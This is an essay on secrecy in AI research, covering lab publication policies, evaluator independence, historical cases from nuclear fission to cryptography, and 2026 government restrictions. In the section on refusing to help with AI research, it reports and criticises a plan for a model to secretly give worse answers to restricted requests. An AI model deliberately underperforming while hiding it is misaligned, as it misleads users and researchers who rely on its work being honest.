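Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up, published its *Information Hazard Policy* in July 2022. The policy allows staff to discuss a "secret" project only with specific individuals, a "private" one with a loosely defined group, and a "public" one with anyone. It covers information that could speed up the development of very capable AI, but not facts that would merely embarrass the company.

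Conjecture kept the lists of names short because a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. That chance falls to 21% if each employee's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. With only five people at 95% each, the chance that all five keep every secret is 77%.

Any employee can ask to start a project as secret, and the company agrees by default. The coordinator, originally the chief executive Connor Leahy, must justify any refusal. Lifting the secrecy is harder, because everyone on the project and the coordinator must agree before it becomes private. To publish a private project, everyone on it must agree again, and they must consult trusted outsiders and get a strong majority of them to agree.

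Unanimity becomes unlikely in a large team. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, a team of four will be unanimous 66% of the time and a team of ten 35% of the time. As more people in the company learn a secret, it therefore becomes harder to publish officially and more likely to leak.

Under Conjecture's rules, anyone who leaks deliberately loses their job, including the company's leaders. Many of Conjecture's employees were young immigrants who mostly socialised with each other and talked about work when they did. The company worried that lonely employees might be more likely to give something away, so two colleagues volunteered as confidants.

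The company planned to review the rule with its staff every quarter. A reader asked for a public report after six months, but acknowledged that an informative one might leak secrets. Staff were not supposed to reveal even the number of secret projects, so outsiders can't tell how much the company withheld under the rule.

### How the large laboratories became less open

In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" and that sharing safety research would become more important. The Charter did not specify who would decide what to withhold, which results OpenAI would withhold, or for how long.

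How much OpenAI withheld varied from model to model. It released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 but described GPT-3 in detail the following year. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it published test results but not the model's size, design or training data. It cited both competition and safety, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it rarely published work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, cites this as a sign of growing interest in stricter policies. Anthropic has also described an internal procedure in which employees decide whether to publish each result by weighing its expected benefit for safety against the risk of acceleration. The company has set no date for publishing what it withholds.

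Anthropic seems to decide what its researchers may publish by separating safety work from capability work. In *Career Update* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini explained his move there from Google DeepMind. He was told that safety should not be a competitive advantage, so the company treats it as research and publishes it. Methods for training the best models count as product work and stay private. Carlini had questioned staff, from founders to junior researchers, for more than twenty hours, but admitted that he might have received assurances others would not get.

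Anthropic's rule also suits it commercially, since the company keeps the research that earns money private and publishes the research that everyone needs. Its stated reason could still be true, but would be more convincing if papers were the only way the company sped up its rivals. Anthropic also sells some of the most capable models available, which shows competitors what is possible and lets others train their own models on the outputs.

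Competition played a larger part in Google's decision to withhold research. Google's researchers had published the design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. In February 2023, about three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff to delay sharing their work outside the company. His department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

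Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter publication rules to the Financial Times in 2025. They said that tougher vetting and more bureaucracy were meant to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that managers sometimes delayed papers for up to six months and blocked others. Mora writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the delays applied to work on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" or sensitive.

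Six months is longer than the average lag between closed and open-weight models, so other developers might match a model before they could read the paper behind it.

DeepMind reportedly held back some research that had little to do with trade secrets. Researchers said the company suppressed work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). A rival could learn almost nothing about how to build a model from a poor score, but the score would help customers choose one, and a paper on a rival's weaknesses could warn that rival's users.

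Carlini's account, written several weeks before the Financial Times report, supports the claim that approval had become harder. He said he could publish his security papers only by forcing them through regardless of the rules. His publication record therefore looked normal from outside, and a count of DeepMind's papers might not reflect the effort the rules added or the papers that less stubborn researchers gave up on.

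Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, feared that DeepMind would become less willing to release work like AlphaFold. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and over two million researchers have used the version that won its creators a Nobel Prize. The reported delays were aimed mainly at generative AI, so her example shows what would be lost if the rule spread to other fields. Google's defenders can reply that competitors built rival products from research Google had paid for.

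Outsiders know about these rules mostly because employees talked about them, which employment contracts can discourage. In November 2026 DeepMind staff challenged clauses that restrict them for life from criticising the company. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had changed the contracts of new hires, but the older contracts remained in dispute.

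### Attempts at rules for the whole field

In March 2019, weeks after OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, invited AI researchers to dinner. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how groups of guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Each group had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model for a breakthrough, such as realistic video generation or an automated search for software flaws.

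The organisers then surveyed 20 researchers, who disagreed about openness. One group thought it was best in almost all cases, another thought a review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They did agree that if the field restricted openness, every organisation should follow the same standards. Leibowicz and colleagues call the sample unscientific, and people who accept an invitation to discuss the problem may take it more seriously than most.

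The guests in the exercise thought a panel could probably delay a result by only a few months or years, because others may rediscover it. They thought the delay would help only if someone used the time to prepare. They also thought it was easier to avoid harm when planning a project than after finishing it.

It is often unclear who should prepare for a dangerous technology. For example, no company can fix people's tendency to believe realistic fake videos. The Partnership on AI considers warning researchers who build detectors for such videos. But anyone can claim to be one, so someone would have to check the claims and might be accused of gatekeeping. Searching for the right people could also reveal that the technology exists.

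PAI describes several ways to limit a delay, which differ in what brings it to an end.

| Type of delay | When the researcher publishes |
| --- | --- |
| Delayed release | Once satisfied that protective measures are in place |
| Evented release | When something outside changes the balance, for example when another group is about to publish similar work |
| Timed release | On a date announced in advance |
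| Periodic evaluation | Perhaps never, but the researcher announces a date for reconsidering |

A timed release is the easiest to check, because everyone can see whether the researcher kept the promise. In a delayed release, the researcher judges whether the protective measures are adequate, and can always decide that they are not.

In 2021 PAI published a white paper with six recommendations for individual researchers, research managers and the organisers of conferences and journals. Broadly, PAI wanted researchers to discuss the possible consequences of their work, managers to look for those consequences early in a project, and conferences to consider them in peer review. The recommendations were voluntary, and each organisation decided for itself what to withhold.

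In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to write about the broader impact of their work, good and bad. It replaced the separate statement with a checklist the following year. An impact statement does not withhold any research, since the conference publishes it alongside the full paper. The Partnership on AI noted that researchers seldom have training in risk assessment, and that a published list of possible harms could give criminals ideas. Authors could avoid this second problem by submitting the list privately.

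There is little public evidence that PAI's recommendations or the impact statements stopped any important result from being published. They may have changed what researchers discuss, or led someone to drop a project before it produced a paper, which would be hard to observe. The clearest reports of delayed or blocked papers come from DeepMind, where the scientists who described the rules said these served the company's competitive interests.

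Lack of coordination explains part of this weakness. A conference that requires all data to be public may reject a paper if the researcher withholds training data, and a funder may insist on full publication. While one company delays a release to prepare protections, a competitor can launch a similar system without them. Researchers who keep quiet can also lose the credit for a discovery.

Wasil and colleagues propose addressing the last problem by storing unpublished findings in a private archive that records the date of each one. Researchers could then prove they had an idea first without making it public. Wasil and colleagues also want laboratories to complete a questionnaire on catastrophic risks before publishing, and to set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams. These boards would know the work well, but their members would be reviewing their own employer's decisions.

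### Refusing to help with AI research

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it tried limiting the model's help with building other frontier models. A capable model can write training software and suggest experiments, so selling access to one may give competitors know-how that papers leave out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives three examples of restricted work: software that prepares pre-training, systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips.

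At first Anthropic hid these limits from users. Requests about hacking or biology went openly to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 itself was to give worse answers to restricted questions about AI development. According to the original document, which Willison quotes, Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, or adding "steering vectors", which are numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction.

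Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The burden on those organisations could be heavy. The limits would affect about 30% of their requests if they sent as many as the average customer, or about 3% if they sent ten times as many.

The announcement appeared on page 13 of a 319-page document and drew immediate protest. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Nathan Lambert called it "appalling". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, found it "shockingly hostile". According to Fortune's (2026) summary, critics thought a tool should either do what a user asked or tell the user that it wouldn't.

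Anthropic backed down the next day. It apologised and said that Fable 5 would visibly pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and that customers who connect their own software would receive a reason. The company explained that a visible limit takes time to make robust because users can probe it to find out what triggers it (quoted in Willison, 2026). It said a hidden limit could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. If so, the visible version probably stops more harmless requests than the hidden one did.

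Hiding the limits was hard to defend. If a researcher asks the model to improve two training methods and it secretly does poor work on one, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the method is bad, abandon it, and publish that conclusion. Customers who know this can happen also have reason to doubt answers that Anthropic did not limit. Once the fallback is visible, the researcher can repeat the work with another tool.

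The visible limits are easier to justify. Anthropic worried that it might help other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how serious the risk was. It also wanted to enforce its ban on using Claude to build competing models. A software limit works even against people who would break a contract. Anthropic can also loosen or remove the limit later, whereas nobody can withdraw what readers have learned from a paper.

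Opponents object to one company deciding who may do AI research with its best model. Anthropic's own staff use the model for research, so the limits could widen its lead. Willison welcomed the new visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's rule: bar the laboratory with the top-ranked model from using it for frontier research, and let everyone else do so. He said this would keep the frontier from advancing, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the proposal as a way to slow AI self-improvement. Howard's rule would spread power more widely, but it might not stop the frontier from advancing, since a follower could use the leader's model to catch up and overtake it.

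Anthropic's third reason was national security. A spokesperson said the company did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their AI chips. All three reasons support limits that also benefit Anthropic commercially, and one heading in the system card uses the term "competitive use safeguards" for them. Nobody has published a measurement of whether the limits slowed anyone. A blocked developer could use Opus 4.8, another company's model or an open-weight model.

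### What outside evaluators may publish

Companies can also restrict what other people publish about their models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

Both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies worried that "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a laboratory, could take its secrets to a rival. The two sides discussed having laboratory employees watch these evaluators at work and barring the evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

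Evaluators can hardly judge a model's risk without seeing some trade secrets. For example, a company's training method may explain a model's dangerous behavior and also be what a competitor most wants to know. A person familiar with earlier evaluations told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them, which gives evaluators another reason to be cautious.

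Until at least 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to review and approve reports from new firms until those firms know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports, but it normally cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose large cuts.

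Under OpenAI's arrangement, readers at least know that something is missing. An approval right is riskier because a firm may soften its report to avoid a refusal. Anthropic has a reasonable case for checking a new firm's first report for accidental leaks, but it could do that with a right to remove specific secrets. The accounts Reuters gathered describe unfinished negotiations, so the final contracts may be better or worse than the companies' opening demands.

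### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

PAI warns that a company may present a restrictive policy as responsible when it wants to protect its intellectual property. Outsiders can't be sure of a company's motives, but they can ask whether it shares its safety results, whether anyone outside the company reviews its decisions, and whether the secrecy expires.

| Rule | Does it let safety results out? | Do outsiders review decisions? | Does the secrecy expire? |
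| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI, 2018 | Only by explicit decision | Not under the published rule | No |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Yes, unless they could speed up AI | Trusted outsiders, before publication | No fixed date |
| Anthropic's limits on capability papers | Mostly, by Carlini's account | None announced | No fixed date |
| DeepMind's reported delays | With difficulty, by Carlini's account | None reported | Within six months for some papers, never for others |
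| Anthropic's approval of new evaluators' reports | Only with the company's approval | The evaluators are outsiders, but the company has the last word | When the firm knows the models well enough, in Anthropic's view |

These questions are a better test of accountability than of motive. MIRI does badly on all three, even though it was a nonprofit with no product to protect. Its staff may have been sincere but mistaken, and outsiders had no way to correct them.

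Expiry is the easiest of the three to misread. A trade secret in AI loses most of its value within months, so a purely commercial rule may well have a short time limit. A method for making a dangerous pathogen might stay dangerous for decades, so a fixed expiry date would suit it badly. A six-month delay makes sense for safety if someone uses those months to prepare a defence. None of the reports on DeepMind's delays mentions such preparations.

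Safety can justify withholding a working attack or a method for building stronger models, and commercial interest can also explain withholding the method. Neither safety nor trade secrecy explains why a company would hide a test that its own model lost, so the reports about Gemini count against DeepMind more than the delays do.

The dated archive that Wasil and colleagues propose could make such checks possible. If a laboratory deposited each withheld result with its reason for withholding it, an outside reviewer could check a few years later whether the danger had been real. The laboratory would have to accept that reviewers might publish their findings.

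## Secrecy requested or imposed by governments

A government can make the same request of every laboratory in the country at once, and can sometimes compel them to comply, whereas a laboratory's own rule binds only that laboratory. In December 2026 news organisations reported that the US government had asked AI companies to stop some research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Scientists and officials had earlier tried to stop the spread of results on nuclear fission, cryptography and influenza.

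### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

In January 1939 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that neutrons can split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released enough new neutrons, the reaction could sustain itself and might power a bomb. He feared that Germany would build one first. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, and raised the idea of not publishing on the subject.

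Szilard persuaded his American colleagues, including a reluctant Enrico Fermi, to hold back their papers. Joliot's group published evidence of the extra neutrons in March anyway. At the end of that month, Szilard's allies cabled Joliot's group in Paris with a fuller plan, under which journals would record the date of each paper but delay printing it. The group replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. The Americans published their papers in mid-April, and a week later Joliot's group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split, somewhat above the true figure. By the end of April, German physicists had alerted two government departments to the possible uses of fission.

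Szilard's plan needed every group's consent, so one refusal ended it. By agreeing, Joliot would have risked losing credit for a major discovery, with no assurance that other groups would stay silent.

A second attempt, in 1940, worked much better. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the editors of American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. It was easier to organise a few editors than every physicist, and the war in Europe had given the editors a reason to agree. Authors kept their claim to a discovery because the journals recorded when each paper arrived. Louis Turner submitted a paper in May 1940 on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium, and it appeared in 1946. The system started too late to stop a June 1940 paper on element 93, which decays into plutonium.

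One of the withheld results might have helped Germany. Fermi's group had found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and concluded graphite was unsuitable, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that British and American journals no longer carried papers on fission, inferred that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. Spies later supplied many of the details, but the Soviet Union still needed years to produce the fissile material for the bomb it tested in 1949. Someone who learns of a secret mathematical weakness needs only enough computing power to exploit it.

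### The NSA and academic cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Until the 1970s, it and its foreign counterparts did most of the advanced work in cryptography. Then researchers at Stanford and MIT published the first methods of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key.

In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to a professional society of engineers, warning that presenting encryption research at an international conference might break arms-export rules. The researchers spoke anyway. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from the computer scientist George Davida. It withdrew both after protests.

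The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. A study group of academics and officials recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers took part, and the NSA rarely asked for changes.

This arrangement avoided a court fight, but it kept little secret. The central ideas were already public, foreign researchers had no reason to take part, and nobody lost anything by declining. In 1989, after the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, his employer, Xerox, decided not to publish it. But Xerox's agreement could not bind the people who already had the paper, and one of them passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

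Openness served the public well in this case. Researchers spent decades attacking each other's published encryption methods, and the ones that survived came to protect online shopping, banking and private messages. Openness also had a downside for the NSA, because strong encryption protects the agency's targets too.

### The flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the natural virus rarely passed from person to person. That December a US advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods, the first time it had made such a recommendation.

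The board wanted public-health researchers to receive the full details privately. Nobody had a workable way to decide which researchers in dozens of countries qualified, or to stop recipients from passing the papers on. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in September, and copies of the manuscripts were circulating. In February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. They thought the findings would help countries watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses.

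In March, after the teams had revised their papers and clarified the risks, the advisory board changed its mind. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. He objected, but applied for the licence and received it. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

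The review began only after the experiments were finished, when many people already knew the results. A pause in the research itself lasted longer. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. The pause was easier to maintain because few laboratories could do the work safely, and those laboratories depended on public funders who might otherwise have imposed stricter rules.

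### Two laboratories find the same kind of weakness

The 2026 findings also concern public-key cryptography. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Jim VandeHei of Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei writes that they and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer.

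On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards designed to resist quantum computers. Outside cryptographers judged it impractical. On Wednesday the NSA advised operators of national security systems to move to the new "post-quantum" standards immediately, and wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Unlike the lattice attack, these discoveries were unpublished. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a joint statement by the NSA and two other government bodies that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call for faster upgrades the same day.

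The government did not name the affected methods, but warning people what to replace almost inevitably tells attackers where to look. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared what the agency recommended with what it left out, and concluded within hours that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Browsers and messaging apps use these curves to agree on secret keys. The security expert Bruce Schneier later wrote that a reliable source had told him the same about one widely used curve.

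Cryptographers can call a curve "broken" even when the attack on it is still impractical. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If someone found an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a figure invented for illustration, cryptographers would call the curve broken. Even at one operation per step, that attack would need about 19,000 times as much computation as Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-5. It would be a serious discovery, but it would not yet put bank accounts at risk.

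On Thursday the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in recent weeks to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

On Saturday 5 December, the two companies issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government. The companies restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and would strengthen safeguards against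 their models helping to develop new attacks.

The statement, which does not mention a pause, defends testing models' cryptographic abilities before release because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

### Whether the research stopped

Later reports conflict. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the government had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether all the laboratories had complied. Reuters reported the same day that they had. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) says the Reuters report covered Google as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

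The companies have probably stopped at least part of the work, since several news organisations reported a pause or a request for one. The NSA's denial could be partly a matter of wording, because an agency that asks for a halt in one narrow field can truthfully say it isn't slowing AI in general. A company can also stop searching for attacks while still testing what its models can do.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) says that Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, also described rules the NSA was considering for future work. Researchers might need security clearances, and the agency would see their findings first. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that commercial AI users might face limits on finding weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

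These rules would go well beyond the 1981 arrangement, under which academics could ignore the NSA's advice and publish. People with clearances accept legal duties of secrecy and can lose access or face prosecution for breaking them. Limits on commercial models would also affect cryptographers who have never worked for an AI company.

Early access to a weakness is also more useful to the NSA than to most agencies, because the NSA could use it for spying before anyone fixed it. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, considers it unbalanced. He wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government, and he wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk about what they learn. As he understands it, the people who know the details have agreed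 to keep them secret. NIST has made only one statement, in which it did not name any affected algorithms.

The secrecy has already done some harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged while investors guessed what the warnings meant. Soghoian worries more about organisations replacing their encryption in a panic, because a rushed change can take important systems down. VandeHei, by contrast, considers the cooperation between the companies and the government smart and proactive. The agencies had good reason to keep the attack secret, because full disclosure would have given attackers a method before most users could protect themselves. They had less reason to leave users guessing which algorithms to replace, especially once Valsorda had published a plausible list.

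### Goldwasser's argument

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography, supports part of what the agencies are doing. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination between the laboratories, the security agencies and academic researchers. She accepts that whoever discovers a threat to systems in use should disclose it carefully, to allow time for repairs. But she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

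If American laboratories stop looking for attacks, they may not learn which encryption methods to replace until somebody uses an attack against them. Goldwasser's argument is strongest for defenders who can act on what they learn. It is weaker when a flawed method takes years to replace everywhere, since each new attack then adds to the danger long before it improves anyone's security. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that major companies and independent experts share her view that research controls would hurt national security. The companies have a commercial interest in avoiding such controls, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

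Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their joint statement to defend their research. But she also credits the strength of modern cryptography to open inquiry and independent peer review, and outsiders can't review methods that stay private. Briefing a few dozen academic cryptographers would partly solve this and be much safer than publishing the attack.

### How long such a secret lasts

Cryptographers have kept important discoveries secret for very different lengths of time. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the same public-key method that three MIT researchers published four years later. IBM and the NSA knew by 1974 of a powerful technique for attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, which stayed secret for about 16 years until two Israeli academics published it around 1990.

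Two laboratories found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that the secret will not last as long this time. A simple rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so two successes in two attempts become three in four. By this estimate, a third laboratory with an equally capable model would have about a 75% chance of finding such a weakness in a similar period. With two such laboratories, the chance that neither finds it is only about 6%. Even if each laboratory's chance were 25%, the chance that none of five laboratories finds it would be only 24%.

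These figures are probably too high. Laboratories that searched and found nothing would not have made the news. The two companies may also have found different weaknesses, and their discoveries may not have been fully independent. Outsiders could judge better if they knew how far apart the discoveries were, but the companies are withholding the dates.

The larger unknown is when others will have equally capable models. Open-weight models have matched closed ones at hacking about four to seven months after the closed model was announced, and the models in this case have not been released. That makes a rediscovery during 2027 quite plausible, though skill at hacking may be a poor guide to skill at mathematics. Others have also known since the December warning that there is something to find.

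The companies' own deadline, the first half of 2027, fits a secret that may last about a year, but the federal deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography is 2030. Even a quick move can't protect old messages. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA release saying that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to read later. They may already have recorded a diplomatic cable that must stay private for 20 years, for example. Secrecy is therefore most useful for information that only needs protecting for a short time.

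The NSA may have known about the flaw before AI models found it. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, notes that the agency dropped the affected curve from its list of approved methods in 2015, and suspects that it already knew of a weakness. The evidence is circumstantial. The chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery "new", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). But a British official would not necessarily know everything the NSA had found, or be free to say so.

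### Export controls on models

Governments can restrict models as well as research results. One way is through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before it had taken practical effect.

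Officials returned to export controls a year later. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

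The withdrawal worked because Anthropic kept the weights and could switch off the service. It also shut out American customers, whom export rules are not normally meant to restrict. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a company that can't quickly check every customer's nationality may have to stop serving everyone.

American export rules generally do not cover information and software that anyone can already obtain, so a developer can place a model's weights outside the rules by publishing them. Published weights also cannot be recalled, so a government that wants to stop a release has to act before the weights are uploaded.

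VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". Secrecy can protect the details of a dangerous ability, but it also keeps competitors, customers and courts from checking whether the government treats companies equally or whether a model was dangerous.

China proposed its own controls on AI exports on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters.

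| Activity | Treatment in the Chinese draft |
| --- | --- |
| Deploying a restricted model on computers abroad | Controlled |
| Letting foreigners use a model through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Sharing technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public | Exempt |
| Exporting technology through a new open-source release | Simplified licensing |

China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

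The draft would not restrict the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, since anyone can already download them. It matters more for their successors, because Beijing could refuse even a simplified licence for a model it considered too dangerous or too useful to a rival. If China stopped its companies from publishing, the lag would grow by about three months at first, because the best American open-weight model was that far behind the best Chinese one in late 2026.

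China may have little desire to do this, because open-weight models win its companies users and influence abroad. But the draft would give it a way to delay proliferation, at least of models developed in China, and American law offers no equivalent.

### What American law allows

American courts rarely let the government forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such a ban. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring arms-export licenses for academic writing on cryptography would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

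Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats some information about them as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. In 1979 a judge used the Act to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar material. Congress has passed no equivalent law for cryptography or AI.

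Software raises the further question of whether code counts as speech, because it both expresses ideas and does things. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the code was speech and that the rules were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then loosened the rules, so the court never settled the question.

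A publisher would find it harder to defend releasing model weights. A programmer can read source code to learn an idea, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. The government could argue that publishing them is more like shipping a machine than printing an article. A researcher could reply that scientists study weights to understand how models work, so restricting their release would restrict that research. Papers describing a training method or a mathematical attack would have much stronger protection than weights.

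The December case avoids these questions as long as the companies cooperate. A company that pauses research at an agency's request has no order to challenge in court, and outside researchers may never learn what they lost. Companies may also agree partly under pressure, because the government can offer contracts, clearances and early information, and can threaten export controls. A mandatory system of clearances for private mathematicians would be much more likely to end up in court.

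### A treaty against some research

The most far-reaching proposal would restrict research in many countries at once. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which stopped publishing its own research by default in 2018, issued a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until someone knows how to do it safely. Its drafters believe such AI could otherwise cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the countries that join.

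The draft limits the amount of computation a developer may use to train a model.

| Training computation | Rule in the draft | Models in that range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10²² operations | No special monitoring | Small research models |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed under monitoring | GPT-3; the 8-billion-weight LLM-jp-4 |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Kimi K2.5; GPT-5 |

People could keep using existing models. Owners of more than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to place them under supervision so that inspectors could check their use.

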